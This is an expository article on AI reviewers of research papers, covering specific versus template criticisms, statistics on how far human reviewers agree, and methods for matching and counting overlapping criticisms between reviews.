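# Specific criticism and template objections in AI reviews of research papers

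## Peer review, AI reviewers and what makes a criticism specific

In peer review, researchers judge a new paper in their field before a journal or conference publishes it. The reviewers write down what they think is wrong with the paper, the authors respond or revise, and an editor or committee decides whether to accept it. According to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), language models became able to take in a full manuscript and produce a credible review of it around 2023. An AI reviewer is a language model that reviews papers, either alone or as an agent with tools. A recurring complaint about AI reviewers is that their objections are generic and would fit any paper. Testing that complaint requires defining "generic" and examining individual objections.

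### Review at journals and conferences

A journal editor picks the reviewers. Most journals want more than one, hoping that together they will catch more errors and offset one another's biases. The work is typically unpaid and anonymous, as Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review*. *Nature Communications* asks its reviewers to comment on the validity of the conclusions, their significance, the data and methods, the statistics, the clarity of the text and the references. It also asks them to suggest only improvements that the authors could reasonably make in a revision. Reviewers write their reports in ordinary prose with no numerical score, and the journal does not ask them for a verdict, which the editor reaches after weighing the reports.

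Machine-learning conferences review papers on a fixed schedule and give reviewers a form to fill in. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had reviewers bid for papers for its 2026 meeting, then gave them about three weeks to write their reviews. Reviewers summarise the claimed contribution, list strong and weak points, recommend acceptance or rejection with one or two key reasons, and ask the authors questions. They also give scores. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, used a form in 2026 that also asked reviewers to rate their own confidence, with "an educated guess" as the lowest rating. Authors and reviewers then discuss the paper for some weeks, and in that time authors may revise it and reviewers may change their minds. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, collects the final recommendations and can call a meeting about borderline cases.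 Senior area chairs and the programme chairs decide the hardest cases.

Authors have to answer the weaknesses that reviewers write down. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split reviews into single objections, each aimed at one aspect of a paper. From here on, "criticism" means one such objection. The human reviews in their sample, all of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, contained 8.8 criticisms on average, and one contained 72. Vague criticism is an old problem among human reviewers, and conferences warn against it. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, tells its reviewers, "Be specific. Avoid vague comments."

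### How an AI reviewer works

In the simplest arrangement, a model receives the paper and a set of instructions and returns a structured review. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) built a typical pipeline for *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*. They converted each manuscript to plain text, kept at most five figures, and put the venue's own reviewer guidelines and policies into the prompt. For *Nature Communications* papers, the model wrote the whole report in one pass. For ICLR papers, it filled in the form field by field (summary, soundness, strengths, weaknesses and so on), with its earlier answers in view to keep the review coherent. The researchers switched off web search to keep the models from finding the real reviews, so the models could draw only on the manuscript, the instructions and their training.

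Kim and colleagues gave three AI agents (running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) a folder for each paper. It held the main text, supplementary files, figures and, for about three quarters of the papers, the submitted code. The agents could open files, run shell commands and search the web, but not the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published paper and its reviews. Each agent could raise at most five criticisms per paper. Every criticism had to state a main claim and then support it with quotations from the paper, the code or outside references, each with a comment on why it mattered.

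Wu and colleagues describe other designs for AI reviewers. Some developers train a model on past reviews; OpenReviewer, for example, was trained on 79,000 expert reviews. Others divide the job among several agents, with one checking the experiments and another the clarity, or retrieve related papers so that the model can judge novelty. The design limits what a review can contain, since a model that isn't given the code can't object to a specific line in it.

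### How widely reviewers use AI

Estimates of how many reviews involve AI vary with the method of counting. Fichtl and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers in which 53% of reviewers said they used AI during peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the detection company Pangram, which classed 21% of 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) applies two other detectors to nearly the same set; MELD flagged 44.6% of the reviews and GigaCheck flagged 16.5%. For the ICLR 2027 reviews, which became public in November 2026, MELD's figure rose to 62.7%, while GigaCheck's was almost unchanged at 16.8%.

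Part of the gap comes from polishing. When Gusev had a model tidy the language of human reviews and keep every point, MELD flagged 39.5% of the results and GigaCheck flagged 7.7%. However, GigaCheck also missed about a third of a set of reviews that five models had written from the paper alone. A polished review still carries a human's objections, so the 62.7% is not the share of reviews whose criticisms came from a model.

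*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), which reports on a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, includes a survey of reviewers whom the conference had forbidden to use language models; 22.5% reported using one anyway. Official use is growing too. The largest deployment that King and Worthington (2026) know of, in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, is at the AAAI-26 conference, which added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. Authors also get AI criticism before they submit. In September, ICLR (2026) offered them a week of free, private feedback from a Google tool and kept that feedback out of the review process.

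### Specific criticisms and template objections

A specific criticism depends on the content of the paper under review and would not fit most other papers in its field. A reviewer could attach a template objection to most papers in the field with little or no change.

Fichtl and colleagues give a clear example of a template objection. They had Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, review 50 ICLR submissions. One weakness it listed was "The paper could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity". A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose before they train a model, such as the learning rate, and it can affect the results. The rest of the complaint says only that more analysis would help readers understand how robust the method is. It doesn't mention a particular hyperparameter, a result in doubt or a reason to expect trouble. Nearly every machine-learning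 paper has hyperparameters and few explore them exhaustively, so the same sentence could appear in a review of almost any of them. The prompt had forbidden boilerplate and told the model to keep only its least generic points.

Compare a criticism that Kim and colleagues reproduce from one of their agents. The paper under review simulates the motion of molecules, and its method describes each new arrangement of atoms in terms of "training states" computed earlier. This requires solving a generalised eigenvalue problem,

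Hx = λSx,

where H holds the energy terms between the training states and S, the overlap matrix, records how far each pair of states resembles the other. As the simulation runs it adds new states. If some of them are near-copies of old ones, S comes close to being singular (some combination of its rows almost cancels out) and the solver can fail. The usual remedy is to stabilise the calculation, for example by discarding the smallest eigenvalues of S.

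The AI reviewer objected that the authors had not done this. It quoted their sentence about the eigenvalue problem and the line of their code that passes H and S unaltered to a standard routine in SciPy, a scientific software library. It added SciPy's documented warning about such matrices and reported that the routine did fail on a singular matrix. It asked the authors either to stabilise the solver or to show that S stayed well-behaved in the runs they published. This is also a grounded criticism, one tied to an identifiable passage, figure, claim or piece of code.

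The boundary is not sharp, because both definitions depend on the field. Near-duplicate states are a risk for a whole family of methods in computational chemistry, so a bare warning about them might suit many papers that use those methods. The hyperparameter complaint would make no sense in a review of a field study of birds. If the field is defined narrowly enough, some specific criticisms become templates. The eigenvalue objection remains specific because it includes a check of the code. The charge is that these authors left out the safeguard, which others using the same mathematics may well have included.

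### What specificity is not

A specific criticism can seem correct and still be wrong. In another of Kim and colleagues' examples, Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed a paper on projected air pollution in China. It objected that the authors had not corrected for the known tendency of CMIP6, a standard collection of climate-model runs, to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. The criticism is specific about the data, the pollutant, the region and the direction of the error, but it is false. The scientist who rated it pointed to the lines of the manuscript, and the equation, in which the authors calibrate the modelled concentrations against observed ones.

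A template objection can be true, because an objection that could be made about most papers will be true of many of them, whether or not the reviewer has read them. ICLR's reviewer guide reprints a human review of a reinforcement-learning paper as an example of good work. The reviewer noticed that the appendix mentions several settings of a regularisation parameter without reporting how each performed, and asked how the choice affects the reward. If the reviewer had written only that the paper needed more analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity, the objection would have been correct but still a template.

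A criticism's importance is also separate from its specificity. The same human review ends by pointing out a stray "ds" in equation 5, which is very specific but hardly matters. A stock objection such as "there is no control group" would fit many weak studies and could be serious enough to discredit any one of them. Kim and colleagues therefore had their experts rate a criticism's significance separately from its correctness. GPT-5.2 produced one criticism that was rated correct but not significant, about a particle-physics paper from the LHCb experiment at CERN. The criticism was that the paper fixed certain parameters from simulation without publishing the values, which was an obstacle to reproducing the result. The expert agreed that the values were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because the collaboration keeps such material internally and does not expect authors to release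 it.

That criticism also shows that detailed wording is weak evidence of a specific objection. It quotes the paper's formula for the signal, a Gaussian combined with two so-called Crystal Ball functions, and asks for the parameters in machine-readable form. Yet if the expert is right about the custom at CERN, most papers from the same collaboration would omit the same things. A rough test is to take out the paper's own nouns and see what is left. Here it is "you have not released everything needed to reproduce this", which would also apply to most of the collaboration's other papers. The ICLR reviewer's question about regularisation becomes "you tried several settings and did not report the results", which would be untrue of many papers. Length is no better a guide. In Fichtl and colleagues' study, GPT-5 reviews of ICLR papers averaged 3,447 words and human reviews 454.

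Finally, a criticism can be specific without telling the authors anything new. Gusev's method has a model extract the criticisms from each review and then group those that describe the same problem. In the paper's limitations section, Gusev acknowledges that the human check covers only the extraction. A reviewer who objected to the unchecked grouping would be making a specific, correct criticism that affects the main result, but would tell Gusev nothing new. Finding weaknesses that the authors have not already stated is harder, and Wu and colleagues list a system, LimGen, whose developers trained models specifically for that task.

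### Two kinds of sameness

When people say that AI reviews are all alike, they may mean that a model raises the same objections against different papers, or that different reviewers raise the same objections against one paper. Baumann and colleagues measure both. They turn each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content and wording, and compute the similarity of two reviews from the angle between their embeddings. Their IntraSim, or within-paper similarity, is the average over all pairs of reviews of a single paper. Their InterSim, or cross-paper similarity, is the average over pairs of reviews of different papers.

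Only similarity across papers is direct evidence of templates. If two AI reviewers each read ten papers, and both find the one serious flaw particular to each paper, their reviews of any one paper will agree closely even though none of the objections is a template. If instead one reviewer always asks for more on hyperparameters and the other always asks for real-world datasets, they will disagree completely on every paper, yet all twenty reviews will be templates. The repetition shows up only when one compares each reviewer's output across papers, which is why Baumann and colleagues calculate InterSim separately for each model in the part of their study where they generated the reviews themselves.

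High agreement between reviewers of the same paper may still be bad, since a second reviewer who repeats the first adds little. But they may agree for several reasons: the paper has a flaw that any competent reader would see, they share a blind spot, or they happen to use the same templates.

Cross-paper figures also need careful interpretation. Embeddings reflect vocabulary and layout as well as substance, so two reviews with the same headings will look somewhat alike whatever their objections. Matching individual criticisms avoids much of this problem, but the result then depends on how strict the match is. In a sample of reviews that Gusev used to check the method, shared criticisms made up 11.1% of the shorter list for two reviews of the same paper and 0.4% for reviews of different papers. The 0.4% is weaker evidence against templates than it looks, because Gusev counts two criticisms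 as the same only if they state the same problem in the same element of the paper. Under that rule, two complaints about hyperparameter sensitivity need not match if they concern different methods.

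## How far human reviewers agree with each other

A disagreement between an AI reviewer and a human reviewer is hard to interpret without knowing how often two human reviewers disagree. Most studies of human disagreement compare decisions and scores, which are easy to count, and far fewer compare the criticisms reviewers make.

### Accepting and rejecting papers

In 2014, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference then abbreviated NIPS, had two committees review the same random sample of about a tenth of its 1,678 submissions. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), the programme chairs that year, describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They assigned reviewers to the two committees at random, but divided the area chairs by hand so that each committee had the expertise it needed. Each committee had at least three reviewers for every selected paper, and the authors replied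 separately to each set of reviews. The area chairs knew which papers were in the experiment, but the reviewers did not. To be fair to the authors, the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted to accept.

The committees finished reviewing 166 of these papers. Both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43 (25.9%). Two committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, so the share of each committee's accepted papers that the other rejected is more informative. The first committee accepted 43 papers in all, and the second rejected 21 of those (49%). The second accepted 44, and the first rejected 22 of those (50%).

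Cortes and Lawrence compare this with two committees that each accept a quarter of the papers at random. Each would reject 75% of the papers the other accepted, and they would disagree on 37.5% of all papers. The real committees agreed more than that, but about half of the accepted list still depended on which committee reviewed each paper.

Other accounts of the same experiment give 57% or 60% instead of 50%. The 57% comes from *The NIPS Experiment* (Price, 2014), a blog post from the week after the conference. Price used the conference's target acceptance rate of 22.5%, which implied that each committee had accepted 37 or 38 of the 166 papers. Of the 43 papers on which the committees split, one committee would have accepted 21 and the other 22. Dividing 21 by 37, or 22 by 38, gives about 57%, compared with 77.5% for random committees with the same acceptance rate. The committees had accepted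 more papers than the target implied, so Price's denominator was too small.

The 60% figure appears in a post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford on the website of Communications of the ACM, next to an acceptance rate of 22%. Langford doesn't show a calculation, but half of 43, divided by 22% of 166, is 59%, so his figure is probably Price's estimate with slightly different rounding. *Arbitrariness of peer review* (François, 2015) takes the 60% as given and builds a statistical model on it.

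The figure to quote is 49.5%, the average of the two committees' actual results. The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at 38% to 64%, which includes all three numbers.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. The programme chairs again duplicated a tenth of the papers, as *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes. This time they recruited twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs for each duplicated paper, then split them at random into two committees, one for each copy. Nobody on either committee knew that a second copy existed.

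The two committees disagreed on 203 (23.0%) of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews went out. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about 77% for random committees. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreed rejections. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, very close to the 2014 figure.

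Many of these disagreements were slight. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a step, and counting disagreements within that margin as agreement lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. Agreement was much worse at the top of the scale, where the two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention and only three papers were on both lists.

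Afterwards, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the 203 disputed papers what the other committee had written, and received comments on 99 of the papers. In 48% of the responses, the chair considered the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7%, the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some comments described an important problem that one committee had found and the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work. The programme chairs rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they thought each had a fatal flaw.

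### Scores

Because a decision depends on a cut-off, a small difference of opinion about a borderline paper can lead to opposite outcomes. Scores show the size of the difference. A common measure of agreement between scores is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between papers / (variance between papers + variance between reviewers of the same paper).

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when all the reviewers of a paper give it the same score and different papers get different scores, and 0 when one reviewer's score doesn't help predict another's. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, calculated an ICC of 0.26 for 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund, so differences between the proposals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings.

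An average over several reviewers is more reliable than a single score. For k reviewers, the reliability of the average is

k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC),

so three reviewers with an ICC of 0.30 produce an average with a reliability of 0.56.

For verdicts such as "accept" and "reject", researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

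In 2014, the NeurIPS committees agreed on 74% of the papers. Random committees with the same acceptance rates would have agreed on 61%. Kappa, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (0.74 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 0.33. The 2021 counts give a kappa of 0.34.

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of journal reviewing, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found a mean ICC of 0.34 and a mean kappa of 0.17. That kappa is about half the NeurIPS value, but the NeurIPS value compares whole committees, which had several reviewers and a discussion, while the pooled one compares individual reviewers. The mean ICC may be too high, because larger studies tended to find less agreement, and a method that gives them more weight lowered it to 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues concluded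 that studies reporting high agreement are less credible than those reporting low agreement.

*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, however, used a different version of kappa to evaluate reviewing at the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, and found substantial agreement about acceptance but not about rejection. The choice of statistic matters most when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two reviewers each recommend revision for 90% of papers and rejection for the rest, they will agree on 82% by chance, and a few disagreements are enough to bring Cohen's kappa close to zero.

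The ICC has a similar weakness, because it can be low when applications are hard to tell apart, even if reviewers' scores are close. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders, all on a scale from 1 to 7. The ICC ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average over an application's reviewers. A foundation called Dam had the lowest single-reviewer ICC, yet its reviewers were also the closest to each other in absolute terms, on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean score. Dam's scores varied less than any other funder's, so even small differences between reviewers were large by comparison.

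Cortes and Lawrence went further with the 2014 NeurIPS scores and tried to separate the sources of the variation. They modelled the score that reviewer j gave to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij,

where f_i is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b_j is how generous or harsh reviewer j is in general, and ε_ij is what this reviewer thinks of this paper in particular. They fitted the model to about 6,000 scores and got variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, then, about half of the variation came from opinions that the other reviewers did not share.

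The experiment's own results suggest that this estimate is optimistic. If two single reviewers' scores correlate at 0.50, the formula for averages implies that the mean scores of two three-person committees should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. One possible reason is that reviewers on a committee discuss the paper, which may make their scores more alike than those of reviewers who haven't discussed it.

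### The criticisms themselves

There is little evidence that reviewers agree better about a narrow question, such as whether the methods are sound, than about a paper's overall worth. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) tabulates results from several studies in which reviewers scored separate criteria. At the Australian Research Council, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.17 for originality and 0.15 for methodology. At the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, it was 0.28 for the importance of the contribution and 0.19 for design and analysis.

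Scores are also an imperfect guide to criticisms. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) describes a study of grant reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health. Each reviewer was consistent in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed from one another, so two could find equally many weaknesses in a proposal and still score it differently. Two reviewers could presumably also give the same score for entirely different reasons.

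To find out whether reviewers see the same problems, the psychologists Donald Fiske and Louis Fogg in 1990 compared, point by point, more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to journals of the American Psychological Association. Two reviewers of the same paper usually had no critical point in common. According to Lee, the reviewers had written about different parts of the paper, so they were not contradicting each other.

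In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with three in common. Random flagging would have produced fewer than one shared paper on average, so the committees were responding to something in the papers, but each missed most of the papers the other flagged.

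Fiske and Fogg studied one discipline more than thirty years ago, and their finding of "no critical point in common" depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same. More recent studies report the overlap as a percentage, which also varies with the formula. Still, Fiske and Fogg's result lowers the overlap one should expect between an AI review and a human review of the same paper, since two human reviewers also usually make mostly different criticisms.

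### Different problems or noise

Reviewers may agree so little because each finds real problems that the others overlook, or because each complains more or less at random. The number of shared criticisms can be the same in both cases.

Low agreement between reviewers does not show whether their criticisms are valid. Suppose a paper has 50 real weaknesses, most of them minor, and two careful reviewers each mention five, chosen at random. Their reviews will share no criticisms about 58% of the time. The probability is the same if the paper has no weaknesses and two careless reviewers each pick five complaints at random from a list of 50 baseless ones. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check the complaints against the paper.

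Lee gives reasons to take the first explanation seriously. An editor may choose one reviewer for statistics and another for knowledge of the subject, and would waste one of them if both wrote the same review. Reviewers who agree that novelty matters can also reasonably disagree about what makes a paper novel. Lee does not claim that this explains all of the disagreement, and says nobody has worked out how much of it is reasonable and how much is arbitrary.

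The Norwegian data fit this view in one respect. Reviewers picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed more than general panel members, by about 15% of the average disagreement, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. If disagreement came mainly from ignorance of the subject, the specialists should have agreed more. But specialists who work outside a panel may also have less sense of how others use the scale, so the result is not conclusive.

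The same study uses a distinction from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Some reviewers are harsher than others on everything, and some are harsher on particular kinds of work, such as quantitative proposals. The same reviewer might also judge the same proposal differently on another day. A reviewer with a lasting preference may contribute a perspective that the others lack, whereas day-to-day variation contributes nothing. Cortes and Lawrence's model includes both in ε_ij because each reviewer scored each paper only once, so the "subjective" half of the score combines them in unknown proportions.

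High agreement does not show that reviewers have read the paper well. Langford points out that a conference could achieve perfect consistency by computing a digital fingerprint of each file and accepting the papers whose fingerprints end in two zeros. Cortes and Lawrence describe two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each. Two reviewers who attached the same template objections to every paper would also agree completely.

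Cortes and Lawrence also argue that, since reviewers will make mistakes, it may be better if they don't all make the same ones, so that a type of paper one committee misjudges has a chance with another. In *Does the Need for Agreement Among Reviewers Inhibit the Publication of Controversial Findings?*, a commentary from around the time of Fiske and Fogg's study, Armstrong and Hubbard warned that an editor who insisted on consensus would tend to keep out controversial findings.

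Cortes and Lawrence also checked whether the reviewers' judgements were right, by counting citations to the 2014 papers seven years later. The reviewers' quality scores had no detectable correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

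### Generic reviews by humans

Humans write generic reviews too. In *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*, Bogner and Verdecchia (2026) surveyed 120 researchers who had reviewed at least one paper in the previous year. When asked what was most often wrong with other reviewers' reviews of the same papers, respondents most often mentioned shallow or very short reviews (82 mentions), followed by generic feedback that authors could not act on (59). When asked about the strengths of their own reviews, 97 of the 120 chose constructive and actionable feedback. Either the respondents were unusually good reviewers, or some of them write generic reviews without noticing.

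These answers show that the complaint is common, but they do not measure how common generic reviews are, because a respondent who had seen only a few among dozens could tick the box. The option also combined being generic with being hard to act on, and these faults do not always occur together. An author can act on "Add a control group" even though it would fit many papers, while a remark about one confusing paragraph may be specific and still give the author no idea what to change.

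The survey is also recent enough that a language model may have written some of the generic feedback that respondents attributed to colleagues. Twenty respondents listed AI-generated reviews among the frequent problems. The NeurIPS experiments, the studies that Bornmann and colleagues pooled, and the reviews that Fiske and Fogg read all predate credible AI reviewers. They are better evidence of how human reviewers behave on their own, but apart from Fiske and Fogg's work, they cover almost entirely decisions and scores.

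## Matching criticisms and swapping reviews between papers

Fiske and Fogg compared reviews by reading them. Researchers who compare thousands of reviews now use a language model for most of that work. They split each review into criticisms, have the model match those that state the same problem, check a sample of the matches against human labels, and convert the number of matches into a percentage. Their choices in this process can change the result severalfold, so an overlap percentage means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated.

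### Splitting and matching

In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out a version of this procedure that Gusev later adapted. They gave GPT-4 one review at a time and asked it to list the review's criticisms, leaving out the praise. Two of the researchers then checked the lists for 639 reviews. GPT-4 had extracted 2,634 criticisms correctly, missed 110, and extracted or split another 63 wrongly.

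Other ways of splitting reviews give similar results. Kim and colleagues split reviews by hand, using the bullet points and words such as "First" and "Second" that reviewers use to separate their points. Gusev had a model quote the review for each criticism it listed, and compared the quotations with 1,930 criticisms that Kim's team had marked. Of the marked criticisms, 96.7% contained at least one quotation.

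It is harder to decide when two criticisms are the same. Kim and colleagues count them as similar if the target and the complaint are the same, even if the evidence differs. In their example, two reviewers object to Figure 2, one because the error bars are missing and the other because the colours are hard to tell apart. These criticisms share a target but make different complaints, so they don't count as similar. If both reviewers said that the error bars were missing but cited different sentences from the methods section, their criticisms would count as similar.

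Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the lists of criticisms from two reviews and asked it to pair them up and rate each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. They told it not to match points that were only superficially similar. GPT-4 was still too lenient in early trials, so they kept only pairs rated 7 or higher. A 7 meant that two points largely agreed but differed in some details, while a 6 meant that they shared a theme but took different perspectives.

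*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), which covers 20 submissions in computer architecture, uses a looser standard for matches. A model labels each human criticism as "same", "partial" or "missed" in the AI review, and a partial match counts as a hit. Many pairs that Liang and colleagues discarded for similarity scores of 5 or 6 would probably have counted under this rule.

*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) matches criticisms without asking a language model to judge them. It turns every criticism into an embedding, finds the closest criticism in the other review, and counts a match if the similarity is above a threshold. This takes little compute but seems less accurate. Kim and colleagues tested two embedding models on 164 pairs that they had labelled with the help of expert comments, and the models classified 77% and 80% of the pairs correctly. Six language models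 that could also read the paper classified 89% to 93% correctly. The gap is probably because embeddings reflect the topic, so two different complaints about Figure 2 look alike.

Two correctly matched criticisms can still differ in specificity. Suppose a human reviewer asks why the authors tried four settings of a parameter and reported only one, and an AI reviewer asks for "more analysis of hyperparameters". A lenient matcher would pair the two and give the template objection credit for the human's careful reading. Most overlap figures don't distinguish such matches from equally specific ones. *PaperCritic* (2026) does, using a matching prompt that requires separate judgments of whether the points are related and whether the AI's point is less specific than the human's, equally specific or more specific. The prompt also includes a warning that a long point can still be the vaguer of the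 two.

### How often the matching is wrong

To test their GPT-4 matcher, Liang and colleagues took 760 pairs of reviews and paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, which gave 12,035 pairs of criticisms. Three of the researchers labelled these without seeing GPT-4's answers and found 780 matches. GPT-4 reported 882, of which 685 were right, so 22% of its matches were wrong and it missed 12% of the real ones. These errors partly cancel out in the total, which is 13% too high.

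False matches do more damage when real matches are rare, as they are between human reviewers. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge 65,704 pairs of criticisms. On their 164 labelled pairs, it had recognised 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the rest. They used these two rates to correct the results:

true share = (reported share − false-match rate) / (recognition rate − false-match rate).

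GPT-5.4 labeled 6.0% of the pairs from two human reviewers as matches. The corrected share is (6.0 − 3.2) / (87.1 − 3.2), or 3.4% with unrounded figures, so about half of these matches were probably false.

The correction depends on a false-match rate of 3.2%, which is only 3 mistakes in 94 pairs. One more mistake would have lowered the corrected share to about 2%, and one fewer would have raised it to about 4.6%. Kim and colleagues give a range of 0% to 7.7%. Every labelled pair also included at least one AI criticism, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 makes the same errors when it compares two human criticisms.

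### From matches to a percentage

Let A and B be the sets of criticisms in two reviews, and |A| the number of criticisms in A. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared criticisms by the length of the shorter list:

|A∩B| / min(|A|, |B|).

The Jaccard index divides it by the number of different criticisms in the two reviews together:

|A∩B| / |A∪B|.

The share of matching pairs is the number of matches divided by the number of possible pairings, |A| × |B|. Liang and colleagues mainly use the hit rate, |A∩B| / |A|, the share of one reviewer's criticisms that the other reviewer also raised.

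Suppose one review has 8 criticisms, another has 9, and they share 2. In a second example, a human review has 6 criticisms, an AI review has 21, and they also share 2. The table gives the result of each formula for both examples.

| Measure | 8 and 9 criticisms, 2 shared | 6 and 21 criticisms, 2 shared |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap coefficient | 2/8 = 25% | 2/6 = 33% |
| Hit rate for the longer review | 2/9 = 22% | 2/21 = 10% |
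| Jaccard index | 2/15 = 13% | 2/25 = 8% |
| Share of matching pairs | 2/72 = 3% | 2/126 = 2% |

Kim and colleagues measure agreement between human reviewers both by pairs of criticisms and by individual criticisms. When each criticism in one human review is paired with each criticism in another, 3.4% of the pairs match, but 25.8% of one reviewer's criticisms have at least one match in the other's review. The second figure is higher because human reviews in the sample contain 8.8 criticisms on average, so each criticism is compared with almost nine others. Multiplying 8.8 by 3.4% gives about 30%, and the actual share should be somewhat lower because some criticisms match more than one in the other review. Quoting the 3.4% figure alone makes it sound as if human reviewers agree much less often than they do.

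The share of matching pairs also depends on how many criticisms each review contains. Two reviews with 4 criticisms each, 1 of them shared, have an overlap coefficient of 25% and a pair share of 6%. If they have 20 each and share 5, the coefficient is still 25%, but the pair share is only 1%. Kim and colleagues limited their AI reviewers to five criticisms, which affects the comparison with humans. The pair share is 5.1% between an AI reviewer and a human, and 3.4% between two humans. But an AI reviewer raises 27.1% of a human's criticisms, nearly the same as the 25.8% that another human raises.

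The second example in the table is close to what happens when nobody limits how many points the AI reviewer makes. For the ICLR papers in *GoodPoint* (2026), a study of how to train models to give useful feedback, human reviewers made 5.66 points on average and GPT-5.2 made 20.72. The overlap coefficient is a poor measure for finding templates in such cases. If an AI reviewer raised 6 good points and then added 15 stock objections, its hit rate would fall, but the coefficient would stay the same because it divides the number of matches by the length of the shorter list.

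The direction of a one-sided measure matters for the same reason. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) uses the share of human-confirmed weaknesses that an AI reviewer also found, averaged over 72 data-analysis projects. This measures what the AI reviewer missed but doesn't account for anything else it wrote, which may include mistakes and real problems that the humans overlooked.

The definition of a match can matter as much as the formula. In Kim and colleagues' data, loosening the definition so that two criticisms match if they concern the same part of the paper raises the share of a human's criticisms that another human covers from 25.8% to 43.8%, and the share that an AI reviewer covers from 27.1% to 64.2%. The AI reviewer is therefore about as similar to a human as another human is under the stricter definition, but much more similar under the looser one.

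Differences between studies can be just as large. Liang and colleagues found a hit rate of 28.58% between two human reviewers at Nature-family journals, while Gusev found an overlap coefficient of 11.1% in a sample from many venues. Gusev's matching rule is stricter, and the venues differ. The formulas don't explain the gap, because the overlap coefficient is never lower than the hit rate for the same two reviews. The overlap also depends on the model, ranging from 10.9% to 14.8% when Gusev had four models extract and match criticisms with the same instructions.

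### The swap test

Liang and colleagues used their matcher for the first large test of whether AI reviews are generic. They collected 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals, with 8,745 human reviews, and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023, with about 6,500 reviews. The journal papers had all been accepted, while the ICLR sample included rejected and withdrawn papers. All the papers dated from after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised their reviews.

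GPT-4 wrote one review of each paper in a single pass. The researchers prompted it to cover the paper's significance, reasons to accept it, reasons to reject it and suggestions for improvement, and to be as specific and detailed as possible. GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at the time, so they gave it the first 6,500 tokens of each paper. That covered a typical ICLR paper but only about half of a typical journal paper.

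Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4's criticisms matched a human reviewer's about as often as another human's did. For the journal papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's criticisms matched one from a given human reviewer of the same paper, while 28.58% of one human reviewer's criticisms matched another's. For ICLR papers, the figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. To make the comparison fair, when they compared two humans, they counted one reviewer's criticisms from the top of the review only up to the number GPT-4 had made of that paper.

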